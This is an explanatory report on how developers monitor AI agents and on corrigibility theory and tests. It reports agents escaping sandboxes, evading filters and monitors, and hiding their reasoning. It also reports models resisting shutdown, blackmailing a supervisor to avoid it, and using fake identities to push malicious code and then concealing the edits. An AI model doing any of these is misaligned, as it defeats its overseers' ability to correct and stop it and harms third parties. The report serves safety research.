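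Recall also depends on how much the monitors see. The pilot review by METR and Redwood found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July. If so, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of the misbehaviour it sees would catch only about 81 per cent of the total. The old system also began its review only when an agent handed control back to its user, so a run could go unchecked for any length of time. METR at first reported that OpenAI had fixed all the vulnerabilities described in the review, but corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still under way.

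Searches of old records provide some of the best public evidence about recall because they can find cases the monitors missed. After the September incident, OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS. According to Mediafax, the monitors hadn't given all of them the expected severity. An alert with too low a severity may never reach a person, so it can fail to stop an agent just as a missed case would.

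A wider search, which OpenAI expects to take months, has already led it to notify dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems. In one case, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out on 11 August, 54 days later. Much of the present system did not exist then, but the case gives an idea of how long an external side effect can go unnoticed when nobody is looking for it.

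### What a replay proves

OpenAI tested its new monitors on the recorded activity of the July agents that breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach.

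This is a useful minimum, since OpenAI could not have justified relying on the new monitors if they had missed the most thoroughly studied escape in its history. But OpenAI built the system after the escape, and people who know what an incident looked like tend to build a monitor that catches it, even if they try not to. The records may also have influenced the design directly, since OpenAI uses recorded incidents to test its monitors. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

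The replay also does not show how often the monitor raises false alarms, because the records come from an incident full of misbehaviour. A monitor that flagged everything would have raised the alarm even sooner.

A replay also can't show what people would have done with the alert. An alert 30 hours before the breach would have prevented it only if somebody had acted on it. Staff had let the hacking tests continue after the June alert, which Axios dates to the 27th.

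OpenAI had used the same method earlier in the year on a model built for very long tasks. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had again picked the situations because it already knew the model had misbehaved in them.

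A fairer test would be to freeze the monitor and then try it on misbehaviour that its builders had never seen. A separate team could write new cases, mix them with ordinary work, and publish both the recall and the false-alarm rate. The September incident comes closest to this, and is more convincing than the replay, because nobody had planned it and the monitors still caught it. But it is only one success, and a monitor with a recall of 50 per cent would have caught it half the time. The public also mostly hears about incidents that a monitor catches or a later search finds, so a list of known incidents makes any monitor look better than it is.

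### A time budget for stopping an agent

Even a monitor with perfect recall is useless if it's too slow. For monitoring to prevent a harm,

detection time + review time + decision time + halting time < time the agent needs to do the harm.

On 20 September, detection took about 15 minutes, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert 3 minutes later. The run continued for about another 150 minutes, almost 90 per cent of the total of about 2 hours and 48 minutes. If staff had taken 10 minutes to decide and then used a stop command that worked within 35 seconds, the total would have been about 29 minutes. A faster detector could have saved at most 15 minutes, so OpenAI was right to work on stopping runs faster.

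The July agents were slow by this measure. The time from escape to halt adds up to about an hour: 30 minutes until an alert, 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and 35 seconds to halt the agents. The agents needed more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face's systems, which leaves a margin of more than 29 hours.

The margin disappears if nobody reads the alert. On a workload that pages staff only during working hours, an alert at six on a Friday evening might wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning, which is about twice as long as the July agents needed. The September reviewer responded within three minutes on a Sunday, but that was on a frontier training run, where alerts can page staff at any hour. The wait matters less if the monitor can stop a job by itself, but then each false alarm interrupts somebody's work.

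Some harms happen too quickly for any reviewer to prevent. In September, the agent got its answer about France after setting its script to wait 19 seconds for a reply. At 19 seconds each, the 18 questions that followed would take less than six minutes, so the agent could have sent all of them before the alert. The questions contained little of value, but if they had contained passwords or private code, stopping the run afterwards would not have recovered the information.

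OpenAI runs its monitoring asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the monitor before it acts. This keeps the agent fast, and the monitoring still works well against a harm that takes many steps over several hours. But if the research agent sends a single ruinous email, the monitoring can only record what happened. To prevent that, a developer needs a barrier or a check that holds the message until a person or another system approves it.

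The internal figures don't apply to customers' agents either. For outside use of models above its critical cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI runs a version of the system that can pause a conversation and alert business customers, but doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. This version also doesn't cover one of the two main ways customers' software can call the models. The evidence that OpenAI's staff respond in three minutes is therefore relevant to the entry decision and to internal access, but it tells us very little about how quickly anyone would respond after release.

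### Why monitoring is getting harder

Much of this system relies on reading what a model writes while it thinks. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) attributes this to luck. The usual design of language models forces them to write out their reasoning on hard problems, and models have been bad at leaving information out of that reasoning even when told to.

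*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, uses three kinds of test to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model's behaviour. In a process test, the monitor must work out how the model reached its answer. In an outcome-property test, it must predict something about the finished work, such as whether the model cheated.

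The researchers score the results with a measure called g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone. The first monitor in the example would score 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.891. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, which makes the measure hard to game. But a good score doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. One with 99 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate scores higher, at about 0.94, yet it would raise about 500 false alarms a week in the same example. In April 2026, the researchers released most of their tests and the code for the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so outsiders can at least repeat the measurements on models whose reasoning they can see.

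*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra's system card (the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model), describes chain-of-thought monitoring as substantially less effective for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do much more without writing out any reasoning, and has much more control over what it does write. Within a year, these changes have weakened the two conditions that Korbak thought made monitoring possible.

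In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons for the decline. He describes chain-of-thought monitoring as the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has made models much smarter even when they don't reason in words.

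OpenAI's main response is to keep graders from scoring the chain of thought. If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning reveals cheating, a model can raise its score by not cheating or by not writing about it, and training may strengthen either habit. OpenAI has seen models learn to hide their intentions this way. So when a training run sets off the monitors, OpenAI neither changes the run's score nor removes it from training. Training may therefore reinforce misbehaviour that the monitors have just caught, unless the ordinary grader penalises the action itself, as it did in September.

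This rule is simple, but OpenAI has broken it by accident. It shared an early draft of its investigation into the mistake with staff at Redwood Research. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* welcomes the decision to publish, but argues that companies need working practices that reliably prevent such errors before they affect several frontier models. A monitorability score measured before such an error may not hold for the trained model, so developers need to measure again after training.

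The other reply is to read the model's internal activity, which is available even when the model writes nothing down. Pachocki is hopeful about combining this with chain-of-thought monitoring, and thinks the problems may be solvable. He also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Activation probes are already practical. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, describes similar systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which probes pass suspicious cases to larger models. But those systems look for misuse by customers, so their results are weak evidence about a model that misbehaves on its own.

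OpenAI is still studying whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. A probe learns from examples labelled as good or bad, and a readable chain of thought is one of the best ways to label them. If models write down less of what they are doing, developers will need probes more but have fewer reliable examples to train them on.

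## What corrigibility requires in theory

Barriers, monitors and stop commands act on an agent from outside. They may not reach a program the agent has started on somebody else's server, and they don't help if the agent has convinced the person on duty that nothing is wrong. In both cases the developer is relying on the agent's corrigibility, and must define it precisely before collecting evidence of it.

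### The four requirements

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definition. A corrigible system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about the fault. It must preserve their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems, and those systems must be corrigible too.

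An AI can therefore fail to be corrigible without ever resisting a stop command. Suppose the research agent notices that the program monitoring it has crashed, and keeps working without telling anyone. It has neglected a safety measure without disobeying anyone. Or suppose it shuts down when asked, but has already started sub-agents that ignore the stop command. Russell and LaVictoire describe an automated scientist that does this and leaves its sub-agents running the laboratories.

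Soares and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button, which makes the problem small enough to treat mathematically. They also require that the agent not cause anyone to press the button, and that it do its normal job well as long as nobody does. Without the requirement to do its job, a program that never did anything would be a fairly good solution.

### Why a goal gives an agent reasons to resist

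Theorists usually describe a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose that finishing its project is worth 10 to the research agent and that a shutdown halfway is worth 0. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a shutdown, its expected utility is 7. If disabling the shutdown button removes that chance but the lost time lowers the utility by 1, its expected utility is 9, so it disables the button. It would do this even without a fear of death, because it can't finish the project while it is off.

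The same reasoning applies to changes in the goal. Even if an agent understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it judges the correction by the goal it has, and so judges it to be bad. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces material MIRI published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the correction to a pill that would make you want to murder people. You would refuse the pill even though your future self might enjoy the murders.

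Soares and colleagues argue that trying to make an agent corrigible by penalizing it for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button gives it a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that don't match the definition of deception. Even if the search fails, the programmers have built an agent that looks for ways around them. Soares and colleagues would prefer an agent with no reason to search.

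The difficulty can arise even with ordinary goals. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents which meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button, either to stop people pressing it or to get them to press it, even when they have to give something up to do so. More patient agents will give up more, since they put more weight on what they could do after the time when they might be shut down. This is a problem for developers who train agents to pursue a task for days.

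A related mathematical argument by Turner and colleagues concludes that agents with most possible goals would tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a fact about most ways of rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. The objection is fair, because developers don't pick goals at random. But it leaves no theoretical answer to whether a particular agent will avoid shutdown, so its developer needs evidence about that agent.

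### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI with explosives beside it and a person in another room with a finger on the detonator. A clever AI that wanted to misbehave would first take control of the detonator. But if it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to.

Soares and colleagues express this as a formula, where U_N is the utility function for the agent's normal job and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If the agent expects 10 from its normal job and 2 from shutting down, it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. If shutting down is worth 50, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting both values to 10 removes these incentives until the research agent makes a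 breakthrough and its job becomes worth 15. It then has a reason to prevent the press again.

Indifference needs a compensation term, f, that moves with the agent's prospects. After the agent takes an action a, its utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

E is the expected value given the action and whatever follows the vertical bar. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press brings the agent 2 + 8 = 10, the same as it expects from carrying on. After the breakthrough, f rises to 13 and both cases are worth 15. The agent will therefore not give up even a little value to change the chance of a press. Once somebody has pressed the button, f is fixed, and the agent can do better only by shutting down properly.

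The compensation also cancels out harm that the agent should avoid. Suppose the research agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and can save time by leaving out the code that makes the machinery stop on command. The shortcut raises the value of the normal job from 10 to 11. It lowers the value of a shutdown from 2 to −100, because the machinery would keep running. f is now 11 + 100 = 111, so a press of the shutdown button is worth −100 + 111 = 11 to the agent. The agent therefore takes the shortcut, and would however dangerous the machinery was. For the same reason, it wouldn't spend any time repairing a broken shutdown button.

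Indifference also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. Such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down if they fail. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

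Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the news problem, but they see the compensation for damage as central to the method. They add that nobody has defined a safe shutdown for an agent in the middle of a job, such as constructing a building. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to repair the balance by letting an agent reject changes to its goal without penalty. It then rewards each action as if the agent had rejected the changes, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent considers only its immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

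Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, would put such an AI in a deliberately weak inner sandbox, with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. An AI too weak to reach the button would do useful work as its next-best goal, while one that became dangerously capable would escape the inner sandbox and switch itself off. Conitzer admits that the AI might instead build other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off, or that its developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI.

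To check whether a trained model is indifferent to shutdown, a developer could offer it a small advantage for making shutdown more or less likely and see whether its choices depend on how well its work is going. The developer would also have to ask it to build a sub-agent and see whether it makes the effort to include a working stop command. A perfectly indifferent agent would pass the first test but fail the second.

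### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to satisfy its human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. When considering an action, the robot can take it without asking, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth

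0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Switching off is worth 0. A faultless human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, she allows only 80 per cent of the good actions and lets through 20 per cent of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2,

which is still the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that thinks its action could be either good or bad always does better by deferring to a faultless human, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

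With an erring human, the result depends on how confident the robot is:

| Choice | Value if the robot is 60% sure | Value if the robot is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

With these payoffs, the robot defers to the erring human only while its confidence is between a third and about 89 per cent, so at 95 per cent it bypasses her.

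Bypassing the human is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. If the robot's 95 per cent estimate is accurate, the human is better off on average when it ignores her. But people most need an off switch when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when this robot stops deferring. An agent that studies its operators for months will also tend to become more confident, so it may defer less over time. A designer could keep it artificially unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful.

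Soares and colleagues had already criticised uncertainty as a solution. They imagine an agent that wants to satisfy people but isn't sure how, and whose programmers defined satisfaction wrongly. It experiments to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty about how to satisfy people doesn't make it accept correction, because it has no doubt about the faulty definition.

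Later work weakens the result further. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that an agent might not value learning, or might not expect to learn what people really want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information could disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the human knows as much as the robot, which isn't true of an agent that has read ten thousand log files its engineer hasn't opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that even an AI assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Limited communication between the two can even make the AI defer less.

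A developer could test for this kind of deference by varying how confident a model is and how reliable its overseer seems. If the model stops deferring once it is confident, its corrigibility depends on its uncertainty, and the developer should expect the model to become less corrigible until it no longer defers as it improves. If the model still defers when it is confident and knows that the overseer often errs, something other than uncertainty must explain the deference.

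### Thornley's agents without preferences about length

A proof that certain agents will resist shutdown also shows designers which assumptions they could drop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes six assumptions that Thornley makes, including that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under these assumptions, an agent that thinks it can achieve more by staying on will prefer to prevent shutdown.

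Thornley drops completeness, the assumption that for any two outcomes an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. His *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The research agent would prefer a good three-day run to a bad three-day run but have no preference between a three-day run and a one-day run.

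An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between tea and coffee, an extra £1 for choosing tea should make you choose it. But if you have no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, an extra £1 for choosing one probably won't decide your choice. An agent that lacks a preference in this second sense doesn't need a compensation term that keeps its options equally valuable and has to be adjusted after every breakthrough or setback.

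Given some further conditions, such an agent compares its options separately for each length of run and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose the research agent faces a 50 per cent chance of a shutdown after one day, and can cut this to 10 per cent with some effort. If it does nothing, it scores 3 in a one-day run and 9 in a three-day run. The effort costs it 1 point either way. An ordinary agent compares

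0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6

with

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4,

and makes the effort. Thornley's agent sees that the effort lowers its score from 3 to 2 in a short run and from 9 to 8 in a long one, so it leaves the shutdown alone.

The proposal works only if resisting shutdown takes some of the agent's resources, which it nearly always will, even if only a little time. By the same reasoning, the agent wouldn't spend resources to repair its shutdown button, so the proposal is better at getting the agent to accept shutdown than at getting it to maintain safety measures.

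Evidence for the property would come from giving the model the same choices many times. It should sometimes pick the shorter run and sometimes the longer one, and a small bonus for one of them shouldn't make it pick that one every time. Between runs of equal length, it should reliably pick the better one. The bonus test is the most informative, because language models' answers vary randomly anyway, which could by itself produce a mixture of choices. Thornley and colleagues have begun to train agents to choose in roughly this way.

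### Harms's corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would remove the competing goals altogether. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes giving a model the overriding objective of empowering particular people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. A research agent of this kind would work on databases only because its principals wanted it to.

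Harms's overview, *0. CAST*, argues that training an agent to have corrigibility as one of many good properties is probably a bad idea, because any other goal can give it a reason to resist correction. For example, a robot that also aims to relieve suffering might leave its operators to do so abroad. Harms also believes that corrigibility is one fairly simple idea, from which obedience, openness, caution and acceptance of shutdown all follow. If so, an agent whose corrigibility was slightly wrong would help its developer find the mistake. Critics reply that a small error in an agent's design could change its behaviour a lot, so the developer might not be able to correct it.

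The hardest part is distinguishing between helping a principal and manipulating her. If the research agent shows its engineer a chart and she withdraws a stop order, the agent may have informed her, steered her, or done both. Harms regards manipulation as the thorniest issue in understanding corrigibility. He has acknowledged that a mathematical version of the goal that he proposed would give an agent reasons to take over the Earth. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI, shares Harms's fear of superintelligent AI but doubts that aiming for this goal would make such a system behave better on an early enough attempt.

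According to the page for Rob Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, there has been essentially no empirical work on models with this goal, and there are no benchmarks or training runs. A useful benchmark would test cases where the principals' control conflicts with each of the other things the model seems to value, such as finishing a task or being kind to a customer, and check that the model puts control first each time. It would also check whether the model reports its own faults without being asked. Even a perfect score would not prove that the model has this goal, because a model with another goal might accept correction while it was too weak to refuse. To tell the two kinds of model apart, researchers would need to look inside the model or find situations where it believes that refusing would work.

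### Nayebi's ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks the ordinary task below four other objectives. In order of priority, the agent should wait for the human's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the lower objectives can make up for disobedience.

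Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to +10 with a weight of 1, and the other weights are 41 for avoiding irreversible effects, 42 for truthfulness, 50 for the off switch and 73 for waiting. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission, so failing to wait lowers its total by 2 × 73 = 146 points. It could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 points from truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects and the task, so it waits.

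Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives is corrigible when it makes a single decision, even if it and the human have different information. If the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly, the chance of a failure is at most proportional to the errors. He also proves that if the environments allow tampering with the reward and some disasters earn high reward, no agent that only maximises one stream of reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment.

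The guarantee is much weaker for long runs. Nayebi's multi-step theorem uses a discount factor, γ, which is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Each safety margin has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the top four weights plus the largest weighted task reward. The margin for irreversible effects can't exceed the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of M, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, and γ below 1/9. An agent that discounts later rewards so steeply is a poor model of one that plans for three days. With γ that low, the upper bound on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra step, so it soon passes 100 per cent unless the agent has learned its objectives almost perfectly.

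Under the theorem, any action without approval is also a failure. A highly autonomous system acts without approval, so it fails by definition. A developer could require approval only for important actions, but would then need evidence that the agent can tell which actions are important.

Nayebi also considers an agent that attackers have altered. He proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which is that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, there could be an agent that runs it and disables its own off switch if the program stops. A checker that always judged such agents correctly would also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

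The result rules out a universal checker, but it's still possible to prove that a particular, simple agent is safe. Checking also becomes possible when it covers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi argues that an efficient procedure that uses random sampling can certify that an agent won't break the rules within that limit, and that a developer could prove the result to an outsider without revealing the model's weights. Ordinary tests try to do something similar. But a certificate for 1,000 steps doesn't cover step 1,001. It also applies only to an environment that somebody has described to the checker, and nobody can describe the live internet that way.

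Nayebi states that his framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models. To show that a trained model has the property, a developer would have to find five separate objectives inside it, measure the error in each and confirm the gaps between their weights. Ordinary training with a single score doesn't produce separate objectives. A developer could also test the model from the outside, by raising the reward for bypassing the human from 10 to 1,000 to a million and checking whether the model gives in. This could disprove the ranking of the objectives but never prove it, since the model might still give in to a larger reward than any the developer tried.

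### MIRI's case that corrigibility is unnatural

MIRI's researchers doubt that developers will get any such design into a very capable agent. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, they call corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with what makes an agent good at solving problems. A capable agent finds strategies its programmers didn't foresee and works around obstacles. The same thinking that gets it past a technical difficulty can also get it past a restriction. An exception for the programmers' restrictions would be fragile, and MIRI expects that pushing hard for both capability and corrigibility would break at least one of them.

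MIRI's researchers also cite failures in simple models. Mathematicians at MIRI's workshops found no good solution to the shutdown problem, even with a single button and two goals. The researchers argue that if there were a natural way to build agents that let people fix mistakes, the mathematicians should have found some trace of it. The researchers concede that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. Nayebi claims a complete formal solution, but its limits over long runs are fairly consistent with MIRI's pessimism.

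Several replies under the article dispute the argument's model of agency. The simple models assume that agents follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, rules for consistent preferences that imply an agent maximises expected utility. Humans, animals and language models depart from these rules. They often follow habits or fixed principles, and thinking takes them time and energy, which the axioms ignore. One defender answers that the axioms are still the best theory available, much as Newton's theory of gravity is useful despite its known errors. A critic responds that physicists know when Newton's theory fails, but nobody has a comparable rule for when the axioms fail.

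MIRI presents one model's resistance to changes to its goals as a fulfilled prediction. Another commenter objects that equally capable models in later work didn't resist, though they should have if capability alone produced resistance. Others answer that models may recognise such tests and adjust their behaviour, which would make both the worrying and the reassuring results less informative.

Harms accepts much of MIRI's argument but replies that if an agent's reasons to resist correction come from goals other than corrigibility, an agent with no other goals should have no reason to resist. This is logically sound, but it depends on training an agent to have corrigibility as its only goal, and nobody has shown how to do that.

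MIRI expects persistent problem-solvers to treat restrictions as obstacles, and OpenAI's incidents support this. The September agent found a way around a filter, and the July agents did the same on a larger scale. But neither incident shows an agent protecting its goals from correction, so they are only weak evidence that capable agents will also treat their developers as obstacles.

Developers could test MIRI's claim more directly by giving increasingly capable models the same corrigibility training and measuring how corrigible each remains when resisting correction would help it complete its task. If MIRI is right, the more capable models will be less corrigible. If all the models are equally corrigible, the critics' theory better fits the models tested so far, although MIRI could still reply that the important change comes only once an AI is powerful enough to resist successfully.

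## Tests of whether AI models accept correction and limits

Researchers test whether a model accepts limits by putting it in situations where it must give something up to do so, and recording what it does. They rely on behavior because they can't yet inspect a model's internals to check whether it is indifferent to shutdown or ranks obedience above its task. Early tests took place in simulated grid worlds a few squares wide.

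### Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grids in which a simple agent moves from square to square and collects reward. Each grid isolates one safety problem. The agent sees its reward but not a second score, which measures whether it did what the researchers wanted.

In the off-switch grid, the agent's path to its goal crosses a tile that freezes it in half of all runs. It can prevent this by first walking to a button that disables the tile. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the grids, gives the rewards. The direct walk takes 8 steps and earns 42 if the tile doesn't freeze the agent. The detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. If a frozen run earns nothing, the direct walk earns 0.5 × 42 = 21 on average, so an agent that maximises its reward presses the button.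 The same calculation led the research agent to disable its shutdown button.

In this grid, the hidden score always equals the reward, so researchers have to watch whether the agent presses the button. In the side-effects grid, the two can differ. The agent earns 45 by pushing a box straight into a spot where it gets stuck, and 43 by going around to push it sideways. The hidden score deducts 10 points for the first route, but the agent never sees the deduction.

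Leike and colleagues tried two RL agents that were recent at the time, and neither solved the grids satisfactorily. This is hardly surprising for the side-effects grid, where the reward favoured the unsafe route. Thornley and colleagues later trained gridworld agents with a different reward, which shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to vary between short and long runs while still doing well in each. So RL can produce roughly the property that Thornley wants, at least in a very simple environment.

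Researchers have recently tested language models in the same grids. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the off-switch and side-effects grids, and another in which the agent can detect whether a supervisor is present and should behave the same either way. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* also turns the grids into written office tasks, such as moving a database. These tasks are probably a better use of the idea, because a language model's training data may well include descriptions of the original grids.

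### Telling a language model to shut down

The best-known shutdown test on language models comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

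The models had a simpler reason than self-preservation to resist shutdown, because they had been told to solve the problems and had not been told to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3. Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. Its rate was 67 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority even if it interrupted the task, and 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

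The interpretability team at Google DeepMind replied that even the stronger instructions were still unclear. When the team told three leading models that complying meant continuing to request problems, the models stopped resisting. They also stopped when the team told them they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable model, although a model that wanted to survive should have resisted more.

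Palisade's best answer to the charge of ambiguity is its result for Grok 4. The instruction put shutdown ahead of the task, and it is hard to see what was unclear about that, but Grok 4 ignored it two times out of three. DeepMind's explanation is probably right for the other models, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that carries on with its maths problems when nobody has told it to stop is behaving much like the theorists' agents, which resist shutdown for the sake of their work. In an emergency, the engineer who orders the research agent to stop won't have time to write an instruction that outranks all the others and explains how to obey it. A corrigible agent should stop when in doubt. By that standard, most of these models did badly without the extra instruction, although developers can apparently fix most of the problem by adding a sentence or two to the agent's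 standing instructions.

That last judgement needs one correction, because the 88 to 95 per cent applies to only three of the thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* emphasises this, and also objects that the test is a single study of one task in which nothing harmful could happen. These are reasons not to use the result to predict a catastrophe. They matter less for decisions about access, because a developer deploys a particular model, which is no safer if twelve others behave well.

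The figures are also out of date. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and the results for o3 and GPT-5 are weak evidence about these newer models. Repeat tests on current models should also use more valuable unfinished work, because a model that readily gives up a list of maths problems may still resist giving up a project it has spent two days on.

In another experiment, Claude 4, an Anthropic model, read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This is one of the few tests of whether a model would pressure a person to avoid correction, which network barriers would not prevent. The contrived scenario gave the model an obvious threat and an obvious way to counter it, so the experiment shows that a model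 can behave this way but provides almost no evidence of how often it would.

### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

Most limits on an agent apply while it is working, and some of the best evidence about them comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to hack them. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking.

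AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody being careful, with no technical barrier as a backup.

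The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents as they worked.

Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are rough because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

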